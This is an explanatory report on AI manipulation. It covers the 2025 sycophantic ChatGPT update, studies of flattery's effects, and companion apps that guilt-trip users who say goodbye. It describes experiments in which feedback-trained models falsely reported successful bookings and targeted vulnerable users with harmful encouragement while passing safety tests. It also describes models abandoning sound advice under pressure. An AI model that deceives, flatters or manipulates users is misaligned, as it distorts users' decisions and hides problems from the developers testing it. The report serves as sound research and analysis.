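# Manipulative AI interactions: how automation scales the harm and how users can be protected

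## What AI manipulation is and how automation multiplies it

AI manipulation occurs when an artificial intelligence system influences a person's choice by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason about it. Most of the concern is about chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, because people now ask them about money, health and family. A chatbot may manipulate its users because of a fault in its training, because its maker designed it to keep people talking, or because the business running it told it to sell something. Criminals also use chatbots to run scams.

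Advertisers, salespeople and swindlers were manipulating people long before chatbots existed. A chatbot differs from them mainly in scale. One system can talk with hundreds of millions of people, so a tactic used in a tiny share of its conversations can still reach many people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, found that conversations with AI systems measurably change people's beliefs in laboratory studies. But it found only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it is effective there compared with what people write themselves.

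### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose someone tells a meal-planning app's chatbot that they want to cancel their subscription. The company would rather keep the customer, and the chatbot could try to do that in very different ways.

It might point out that the customer opened the app on 22 days last month and that the annual plan costs a third less. The customer can check both figures and still cancel, so this is rational persuasion, meaning influence through reasons and evidence the person can examine.

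Or it might reply that people who quit usually put the weight back on, and ask whether the customer's children deserve that. This reply is manipulation, which the Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines as deliberately circumventing or degrading a person's capacity to reason. The paper's list of manipulative cues includes appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and invented urgency.

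If the chatbot falsely claimed that cancelling would erase the customer's saved recipes, that would be deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Akbulut's team treats deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. But people can also manipulate others with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes that really happened.

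Coercion removes a person's options without interfering with their reasoning. A chatbot that refused to hand over the customer's diet records until they renewed would be coercing them. The customer might understand the situation perfectly and renew because every other choice was worse. A nudge rearranges the options without removing any, as when the chatbot lists "pause for a month" above "cancel" and each takes one tap. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate and about which psychological mechanisms would make one manipulative.

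Two further terms describe products and models rather than single replies. A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interests, whether or not its maker intended it. A familiar example is a subscription that is much harder to cancel than to start. Designers mostly build these by hand, but the equivalent in a chatbot can be a conversational habit that nobody designed, such as asking another question whenever the user says goodnight. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. A chatbot that calls a weak business plan brilliant may have nothing to sell, and the user may enjoy the praise, but it impairs their judgment when they are deciding whether to invest their savings.

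The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and the main dispute is whether manipulation must be hidden. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if a person notices and accepts it, and coercion if the person notices but does not accept it, which leaves manipulation as influence that goes at least partly unnoticed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation only as "often" covert, which seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) points out that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. The meal-planning customer may likewise see exactly what the chatbot is doing and still give in.

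A definition of manipulation based on its effect on reasoning covers guilt trips, but it also requires many judgment calls about emotional appeals. A graphic picture of a smoker's lungs works on feelings and may contain no new information, yet few people would call it manipulative. Any count of "manipulative replies" therefore depends on which emotional appeals the person counting considers manipulative.

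### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

A guilt trip is objectionable even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever an attempt to influence someone subverts their judgment, from outcome harm, which occurs when the person ends up worse off. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that scares a smoker into quitting with a made-up statistic causes process harm but probably adds years to the smoker's life. If a chatbot makes an honest case for an investment fund and the fund later collapses, a user who invested suffers outcome harm without process harm.

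Not everyone accepts that the process of manipulation is itself a harm. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves its targets to make their own choices and is a normal part of harmless things like courtship. On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who manipulates a woman into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. Most people would call the friend justified, but most would also think it better if the friend had found an honest way to do it. That preference for honesty is hard to explain if only outcomes matter.

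Distinguishing manipulative tactics from the harm they cause is also useful when testing chatbots. A developer can look for manipulative tactics in transcripts before releasing a model. Finding out whether people ended up worse off requires following them afterwards, and researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm to measure it. Studies therefore tend to report a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking with it. Efficacy is an imperfect measure of outcome harm because those changes may be for the better.

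### Where the tactics come from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers build the model in stages, and manipulation can enter at almost any stage.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict words across an enormous body of text. That text includes novels, sales pitches and online arguments, so the model also learns manipulative language, which developers struggle to filter out because it can be subtle. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of good replies written by people or other models.

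Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores are called reward signals. OpenAI combines several, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight on each one shapes how the finished model behaves.

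Last, the business that offers the chatbot to customers (the operator) writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users do not usually see. The meal-planning company's prompt might include a line about retaining anyone who tries to cancel.

Rewarding a model for pleasing users is a problem because a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the reply helped the person or merely flattered them. OpenAI partly blamed this kind of reward signal when an April 2025 update made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic.

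In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one set-up, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave bad ratings when they heard about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was claiming, without being told to, that bookings had gone through, or trying to talk users out of the trip by asking about the weather in New York.

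### Whether a tactic needs an intention behind it

A travel agent who said the same things as that model would be lying. It is harder to say whether the model deceived anyone, because deception is usually defined as deliberate, and it is far from obvious what would count as deliberate in a program that produces a sentence because similar sentences scored well.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a notion of intent that requires no view about machine minds. On their account, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning how that behaviour will serve some objective. They concede that researchers have not agreed on how to measure this, particularly in language models, whose internal workings are hard to read. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent seems too loose. It would cover a system that tries out replies more or less at random during training and hits on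 a manipulative one once and never again.

Some philosophers hold that manipulation never requires intent, others that software cannot manipulate at all, and others that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that to manipulate is to influence people without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons, which describes a system trained only on approval fairly well. Intent is hard to pin down in humans too. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without realising it, by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how.

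*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places where lawyers could look for the missing intention: the designer, the product, the user, or, as in negligence law, the system's foreseeable effects. Foreseeability looks the most workable, because it depends on what a company knew or should have known, which company records can establish. It is also getting harder for companies to claim they didn't foresee manipulation. In Google DeepMind's tests, a model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate still used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies.

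A customer who gives in to a guilt trip has the same experience whatever went on inside the model. Intent affects who is to blame, but it has much less to do with whether the customer needed protection.

### The arithmetic of scale

The number of harmful conversations a chatbot produces in some period is a simple product:

> harmful conversations = users × conversations per user × probability of harm per conversation

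A hypothetical chatbot with 100 million users who each have 10 conversations a month would have a billion conversations a month. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, that would be 100,000 harmful conversations a month.

A rate that low is easy to miss in testing. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones, and would need to read around 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

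Total harm also depends on severity. A hundred thousand people overpaying by five dollars is a different problem from a hundred people abandoning their medication, and counting conversations doesn't capture the difference. Small harms can also add up, both across a population and within one person's life. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a platform that keeps people scrolling when they would rather stop. They may leave the laundry undone one evening, but can lose years if scrolling becomes a habit.

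The formula also counts conversations rather than people, so the 100,000 harmful conversations could belong to 100,000 users who each had one or to 2,000 heavy users who each had 50. The second case is more worrying for those users and calls for a different remedy, because months of bad replies are harder to dismiss than a single one.

There is some reason to expect clustering. Williams and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with a therapy-style chatbot in which only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and encourage things like drug use in them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This was easier than it would be with real people, because each simulated user came with a background description hinting at whether they were gullible or independent. Real people reveal such traits less clearly, though they still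 reveal a good deal over a long conversation.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) does a similar calculation with real figures, counting people instead of conversations. It estimates that about 243 million people in the United States were using conversational AI each week by December 2025, and that around 0.15% of them, or roughly 365,000 people a week, had a conversation of the type it was monitoring. The estimate assumes that users of other chatbots behave like OpenAI's, an assumption that becomes less reliable as OpenAI's share of users falls.

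Under the same framework, total harm can rise even as each use becomes less harmful, because more people are using the system. In the invented example, halving the probability of harm while tripling the number of users would raise the monthly total from 100,000 to 150,000, even though the company could truthfully report that its chatbot had become twice as safe.

### What automation changes

Automation changes five things about manipulation, beginning with reach. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in early December 2026, according to DoNews' Chinese news report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, up from about 140 million in January 2024. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or some 26 each.

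Automation also reduces the cost of each conversation to almost nothing. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) describes a university course whose chatbot cost about $2.85 per student for the autumn 2024 semester. Students made around 35 requests each, so a request cost about eight cents, less than any human tutor or con artist would work for.

Everyone who uses a chatbot is exposed to the same defects. A bad financial adviser harms only their own clients, but a fault in a model update can reach the entire user base in a day or two.

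Training on user reactions can produce tactics that no designer thought of, because it makes any behavior that earns approval more common, as with the imaginary flight bookings.

Finally, a chatbot can tailor every reply to the user, at any hour, without getting tired. The evidence that personalisation makes it more persuasive is mixed. Some of the studies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it added about three percentage points to persuasion, and others found little or no effect.

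However, influence can remain expensive even when text is cheap, because getting material in front of people often costs more than producing it. That cost limits someone flooding the internet with propaganda, but it limits a company much less if its chatbot already has an audience. People also have more at stake in their own lives than in an experiment, and they hear from others who disagree, both of which can make them harder to influence.

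### The same reach in the other direction

Automation can spread good influence as well as bad. In one experiment, 2,190 people had a short conversation with a model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. A counsellor or teacher could perhaps do as well with one person at a time, but could not talk to a million people.

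Fixes can spread as quickly as the harm, because a developer can rewrite a system prompt or restore an older model for all users at once. This is faster than retraining a sales force that has picked up bad habits. OpenAI took only about 24 hours to roll back the update that made its model flatter users.

Chatbot conversations can also be recorded and searched, unlike most door-to-door sales pitches, though this reduces users' privacy. To find manipulation in the logs, a company needs a workable definition of it, and outside researchers need access that companies may not want to give. Standard tests can miss the problem. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate often scored no worse than before on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. With only 2% of users being manipulated, a random sample of conversations would have looked almost entirely healthy, so a reviewer would have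 had to look for the vulnerable users first.

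## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users so heavily. OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and none of its checks before release measured sycophancy. The company then published a frank account of its mistakes, so outsiders can trace how a chatbot became manipulative without anyone intending it. Researchers have since measured how such flattery affects people, and they disagree about how much harm it causes.

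### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By OpenAI's own description, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

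On Sunday night, OpenAI staff rewrote the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

The restored version, which OpenAI described as more balanced, was probably still quite sycophantic, though less so than the one it replaced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. Several families have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in a relative's death.

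OpenAI ran a series of checks before release but missed a problem that users spotted in an afternoon. It tested the model on fixed sets of questions covering things like maths, coding and chat. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The results of both looked good. People preferred the replies from the winning candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

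Some of the people whose job was to chat with new models and judge how they felt to use told colleagues that HH seemed slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers were more worried about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss the model's sycophancy. Either way, the company's leaders gave more weight to good numbers than to a few people's unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

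OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests checked for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B test could not make up for this because, like the training, it treated users' approval as a sign of quality. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore do well on it.

### How a little approval can tip the training

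A small change in the weight on approval can reverse what a model learns. Suppose a developer scores each reply for quality and for approval, and trains the model on a weighted average of the two. A user has asked about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the rest, the totals are:

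> honest reply: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
>
> flattering reply: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply scores higher than the honest one once 0.7*w* exceeds 0.2, or when *w* is above about 0.29. Raising the weight from 0.25 to a third changes the honest reply's score from 0.70 to 0.67 and the flattering reply's from 0.675 to 0.70. These changes are small, but training now pushes the model towards flattery round after round.

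A model can become more flattering without anyone deciding that honesty matters less. Suppose quality has a weight of 3 and approval a weight of 1, so approval makes up a quarter of the total. If an engineer adds another approval signal with a weight of 0.5, approval's share rises to 1.5 out of 4.5, or a third, and the honest reply now scores lower than the flattering one. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened. In its early assessment, the new signal from clicks, together with other changes to the model's memory and training data, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI gave no weights, so the numbers here only illustrate the mechanism.

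The tipping point also differs from question to question. If someone asks for help with an equation, the correct answer tends to please them, so a model can be honest and still get approval. Flattery gets more approval than honesty when the truth is unwelcome, as it often is with business plans, quarrels and symptoms. A model could therefore become much more flattering on those subjects while its maths and coding scores stayed the same.

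Williams and colleagues published their warning about training on user feedback in November 2024, five months before the update. They showed that a model could learn to target a susceptible 2% of users, and explained why users' clicks are riskier than ratings from annotators, whom developers pay to judge replies. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and training rewards the model for whatever works on that particular person.

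In another of their set-ups, the simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers also gave a model trained on the therapy-style conversations a private scratchpad to reason in before it replied. Its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the original. Because the users were simulated, the results show that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people.

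Training on people's approval is not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. The tests checked whether a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, echoed the user's opinions, or took the user's side when giving personal advice. Most of the sycophancy appeared before the developers trained the models on people's preferences. On the personal-advice test, one model scored 41% after pretraining, 77% after fine-tuning on examples of good replies, and 74% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

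The team also looked for the source in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers, confirmed that strengthening or weakening it changed the model's behaviour, and then measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. For all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most came from the fine-tuning stage. Yang and colleagues accept that this suggests, but doesn't prove, that those datasets caused the behaviour.

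Their result doesn't rule out user clicks as a cause of the flattery in OpenAI's update. Preference training in the models they studied used prepared pairs of better and worse replies, which are quite different from people's raw reactions to answers about their own lives. The two accounts are compatible if a model learns a basic level of flattery from its training text and example replies, and a badly weighted approval signal then increases it. In that case, a developer who removed the clicks from training would still have a fairly sycophantic model.

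### What flattery does to people

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026). The team first measured how often 11 models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed something a user had done or was planning to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

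That average covers three different collections of questions. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second collection consisted of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The third consisted of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

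The paper labels each model's result on the advice questions with its difference from the human 39%, so "48% higher" seems to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87% against 39%. The headline figure of 49% is probably also in points, since it matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. The endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 1,432 replies to the statements about harmful acts counted. If the rest were neutral, the models endorsed roughly one in ten of all those statements, which is still bad but much less alarming than 47%.

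The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each compared a chatbot that endorsed the person's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. In the first two, participants imagined that they were in the wrong in one of four quarrels and read a single reply. In the third, they chatted for eight rounds about a conflict from their own past. Afterwards they rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make things better.

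| Experiment by Cheng and colleagues | People | Feeling in the right, flattered vs. not | Willingness to repair, flattered vs. not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where flattery raised people's sense of being right by about one point out of seven and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by half a point. These changes are modest, but they came from one short conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had talked to the disapproving chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the flattering one. One likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other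 person's point of view less often.

A cool, machine-like tone was no safer than a warm one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no difference to its influence either. In that experiment, everyone read replies written by an AI, but the researchers told half the participants that a person was the author. People who thought the advice came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it swayed them just as much. A label is therefore likely to be weak protection against flattery. People who saw their adviser as more objective were more affected, and participants often described the flattering model as "fair" or "honest".

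People also rated the flattering chatbot's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. Ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude suggest a similar pattern. If users reward behaviour that misleads them, a company guided by their reactions will tend to build more of it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will correct this.

### Flattering compared with what?

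Whether endorsing people 49% more often than humans do is a fault depends on which humans are used for comparison. The human baseline on the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned. The result shows that chatbots often side with people whom a crowd of strangers thought were in the wrong. It cannot show that the crowd was right, since the voters, like the chatbots, had heard only one side. It also cannot show what a relative or colleague would have told the same person.

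In *Social Calibration of Sycophantic A.I.*, a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng (2026) argued that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in real life, and that humans are probably sycophantic too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic, and that empathy is part of why people use chatbots.

In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users think of AI as neutral. Their results held up when they replaced the Reddit baseline with one from paid online workers. They said it remains an open question whether friends and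 relatives would respond more or less like the chatbots.

That defence of the baseline seems reasonable when someone turns to a chatbot for an impartial view, because impartial strangers are then the right comparison. When the chatbot replaces a talk with a friend, the friend is the more useful comparison, and nobody has measured that. The dispute also matters less because the three experiments compare one chatbot with another and don't use a human baseline. In those experiments, the flattering chatbot left people more sure of themselves than the other one did.

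But the experiments compared only endorsement with disapproval. They included no neutral replies, because people tended to read those as agreement, and no group that went without a chatbot. So we can't tell from the results whether a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than if they had kept their quarrel to themselves.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. The researchers gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or where a stock price was heading. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one that the researchers had instructed to be extra sycophantic.

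The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Yet users who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone, which suggests that flattery doesn't simply harden people's views. The chatbot's users also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

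This is probably because even a flattering adviser passes on useful facts and some objections. People who used AI at least weekly may also have learned to discount the flattery, since their choices moved closer together than those of occasional users. The extra sycophantic chatbot still brought people together less than the ordinary one did, although it left them no further apart than people who had talked to no one.

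Both studies can be right, because a flattering adviser can be worse than a candid one and still better than none. The studies also looked at very different decisions. Dividing a sum of money in an experiment is unlikely to threaten someone's opinion of themselves as much as a fight with their sister does. A chatbot can also supply facts about share prices, but its only information about a personal quarrel is what the user has told it. So Conlon and Schwardmann's result shouldn't reassure us about the conversations that Cheng's team studied, and we shouldn't assume from Cheng's result that chatbots distort decisions in general.

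The studies conflict more directly over whether people want to be flattered. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like moderate agreement better than being told off, but tire of it when it becomes excessive. OpenAI's experience doesn't settle the question, because the people in its A/B test preferred the more flattering version but its most vocal users hated it.

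### Training and testing against flattery

OpenAI first responded by rewriting the system prompt, but system prompts have a more limited effect than further training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored replies for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal. In the earlier calculation, this is like subtracting points from the flattering reply until the honest one scores higher again.

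OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a sycophancy score, and this seems to have reduced flattery. On a fixed set of test messages, the GPT-5 model that handled everyday chats scored 0.052 for sycophancy, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In a random sample of replies to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI did the grading itself, and part of the improvement on the test messages may come from the model learning to score well rather than to flatter less. The figures from real users are better evidence, but they still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. GPT-4o also had a reputation for flattery, which may make the improvement look larger.

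The company also changed its launch process. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The last promise most directly addresses what went wrong in April, when the company had the warning but no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

Ordinary tests can still miss rare behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated the rates of various safety problems by taking recent conversations between users and an older model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the results. A developer could test for flattery in the same way, using questions people really ask, including awkward ones about their marriages and symptoms.

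The experiments by Williams and colleagues give some reason for caution about such fixes. When they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, the chatbot remained nearly as harmful in therapy-style conversations. Its scores on public safety tests improved, however, which would have falsely reassured a developer. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking set-up, this stopped the chatbot from lying about tickets it had failed to buy, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to catch. Their model was small and they were trying to provoke the problem, so a large company with better tools may have more success.

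If Yang and colleagues are right about where sycophancy comes from, developers should also start earlier, by checking the example replies they use in fine-tuning. That might be cheaper than training a model to flatter and then training it to stop. It would also place responsibility on developers for the data they choose, whereas the usual explanation places it on users for liking compliments.

Commercial pressure works against all of this. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI let customers choose a "friendly" personality. A friendly chatbot need not be sycophantic, and Cheng's team found that warmth alone did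 not harm people's judgment. But a company that tries to increase daily visits is using the same measure that made HH look like a success.

### How models score in 2026

Models still flatter people, though the problem doesn't appear to be growing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their study. So far, this is some evidence against the fear that competition will make chatbots ever more flattering.

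Models differ widely in how much they validate users. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' replies to people describing conflicts at work and in their private lives. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 validated people least. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8, validated them most, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell in the lower or middle part of the range. Many of the models were more flattering about personal conflicts, the kind of conversation in which Cheng's team found harm, than about conflicts at work.

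Developers report on sycophancy unevenly. Anthropic included it in the published safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. On Anthropic's own test, the later Opus 4.7 scored close to earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, according to the news report *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). The company's expert testers still found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the models that ChatGPT began using in August 2026, covers emotional reliance and mental health but has no section on sycophancy, unlike the GPT-5 document a year earlier. OpenAI may well still test for it, but readers can't tell from that document whether the improvement has lasted.

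A model that gives a sound answer to a neutral question may also abandon that answer when the user presses it to agree. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked four models about a dementia care practice that risked deceiving the patient. The researchers worded the question in five ways, and the last put the most social pressure on the model to agree. They scored the answers against seven criteria, such as whether they mentioned the risk of deception or suggested an honest alternative.

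| Model | Score out of 7, first wording | Score out of 7, most pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Every model got worse. Mistral Large gave a good answer to the first wording, but with the last it helped carry out the plan and dropped almost all the concerns it had raised. The averages are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the researchers scored only about five answers per wording, so small gaps between models mean little. Mistral Large's drop from 6.0 to 0.2 is too big to dismiss as an effect of the small sample. Someone who had tested only the first wording would have ranked it above Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tired relative who has already made up their mind is more likely to use the last wording.

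## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. Popular ones include Replika, where each user talks to a single companion, and Character.AI, which offers millions of user-created characters. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. A companion app that makes it hard to leave may therefore be doing what its maker wants, unlike OpenAI's flattering update, which was a mistake that the company withdrew within days.

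The best evidence on how companion apps discourage users from leaving comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). It found that five popular apps answered 37% of goodbyes with guilt, teasers or other emotional pressure, and that replies like these kept people chatting. The relative increase was large, but it amounted to about a minute and a half of extra chat at most. The study did not measure how hundreds of such goodbyes affect someone who uses an app every day.

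### How the apps answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. To measure how often, De Freitas and his co-authors searched three sets of real conversations for 60 parting phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". A parting phrase appeared in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early general-purpose chatbot; 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion; and 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness.

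Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. That is plausible, but the researchers searched whole conversations, and longer conversations contain more text in which a parting phrase could appear.

The team then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps, using GPT-4o in place of real users. GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people sorted them by hand.

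PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The average for the first five apps is 37%, or 31% with Flourish included. A draft from August 2025 reported 43% instead of 37%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and later tested five of them on people.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages per person after the goodbye, in the experiment |
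|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Teaser (fear of missing out) | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 |
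| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested |
| Polite goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

Some users may want this kind of drama. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and someone who picks a jealous vampire may like it when the character grabs their arm to stop them leaving. That explanation is weaker for Replika, which its maker presents as a supportive companion but which still pressured users in almost a third of goodbyes.

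These replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship between the user and the character. But the audit can't show what causes them, and De Freitas and his co-authors leave the question open. A developer may have instructed the model to hold on to users, training may have rewarded long conversations, or the model may have picked up clingy farewells from romantic fiction.

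### Why people stayed

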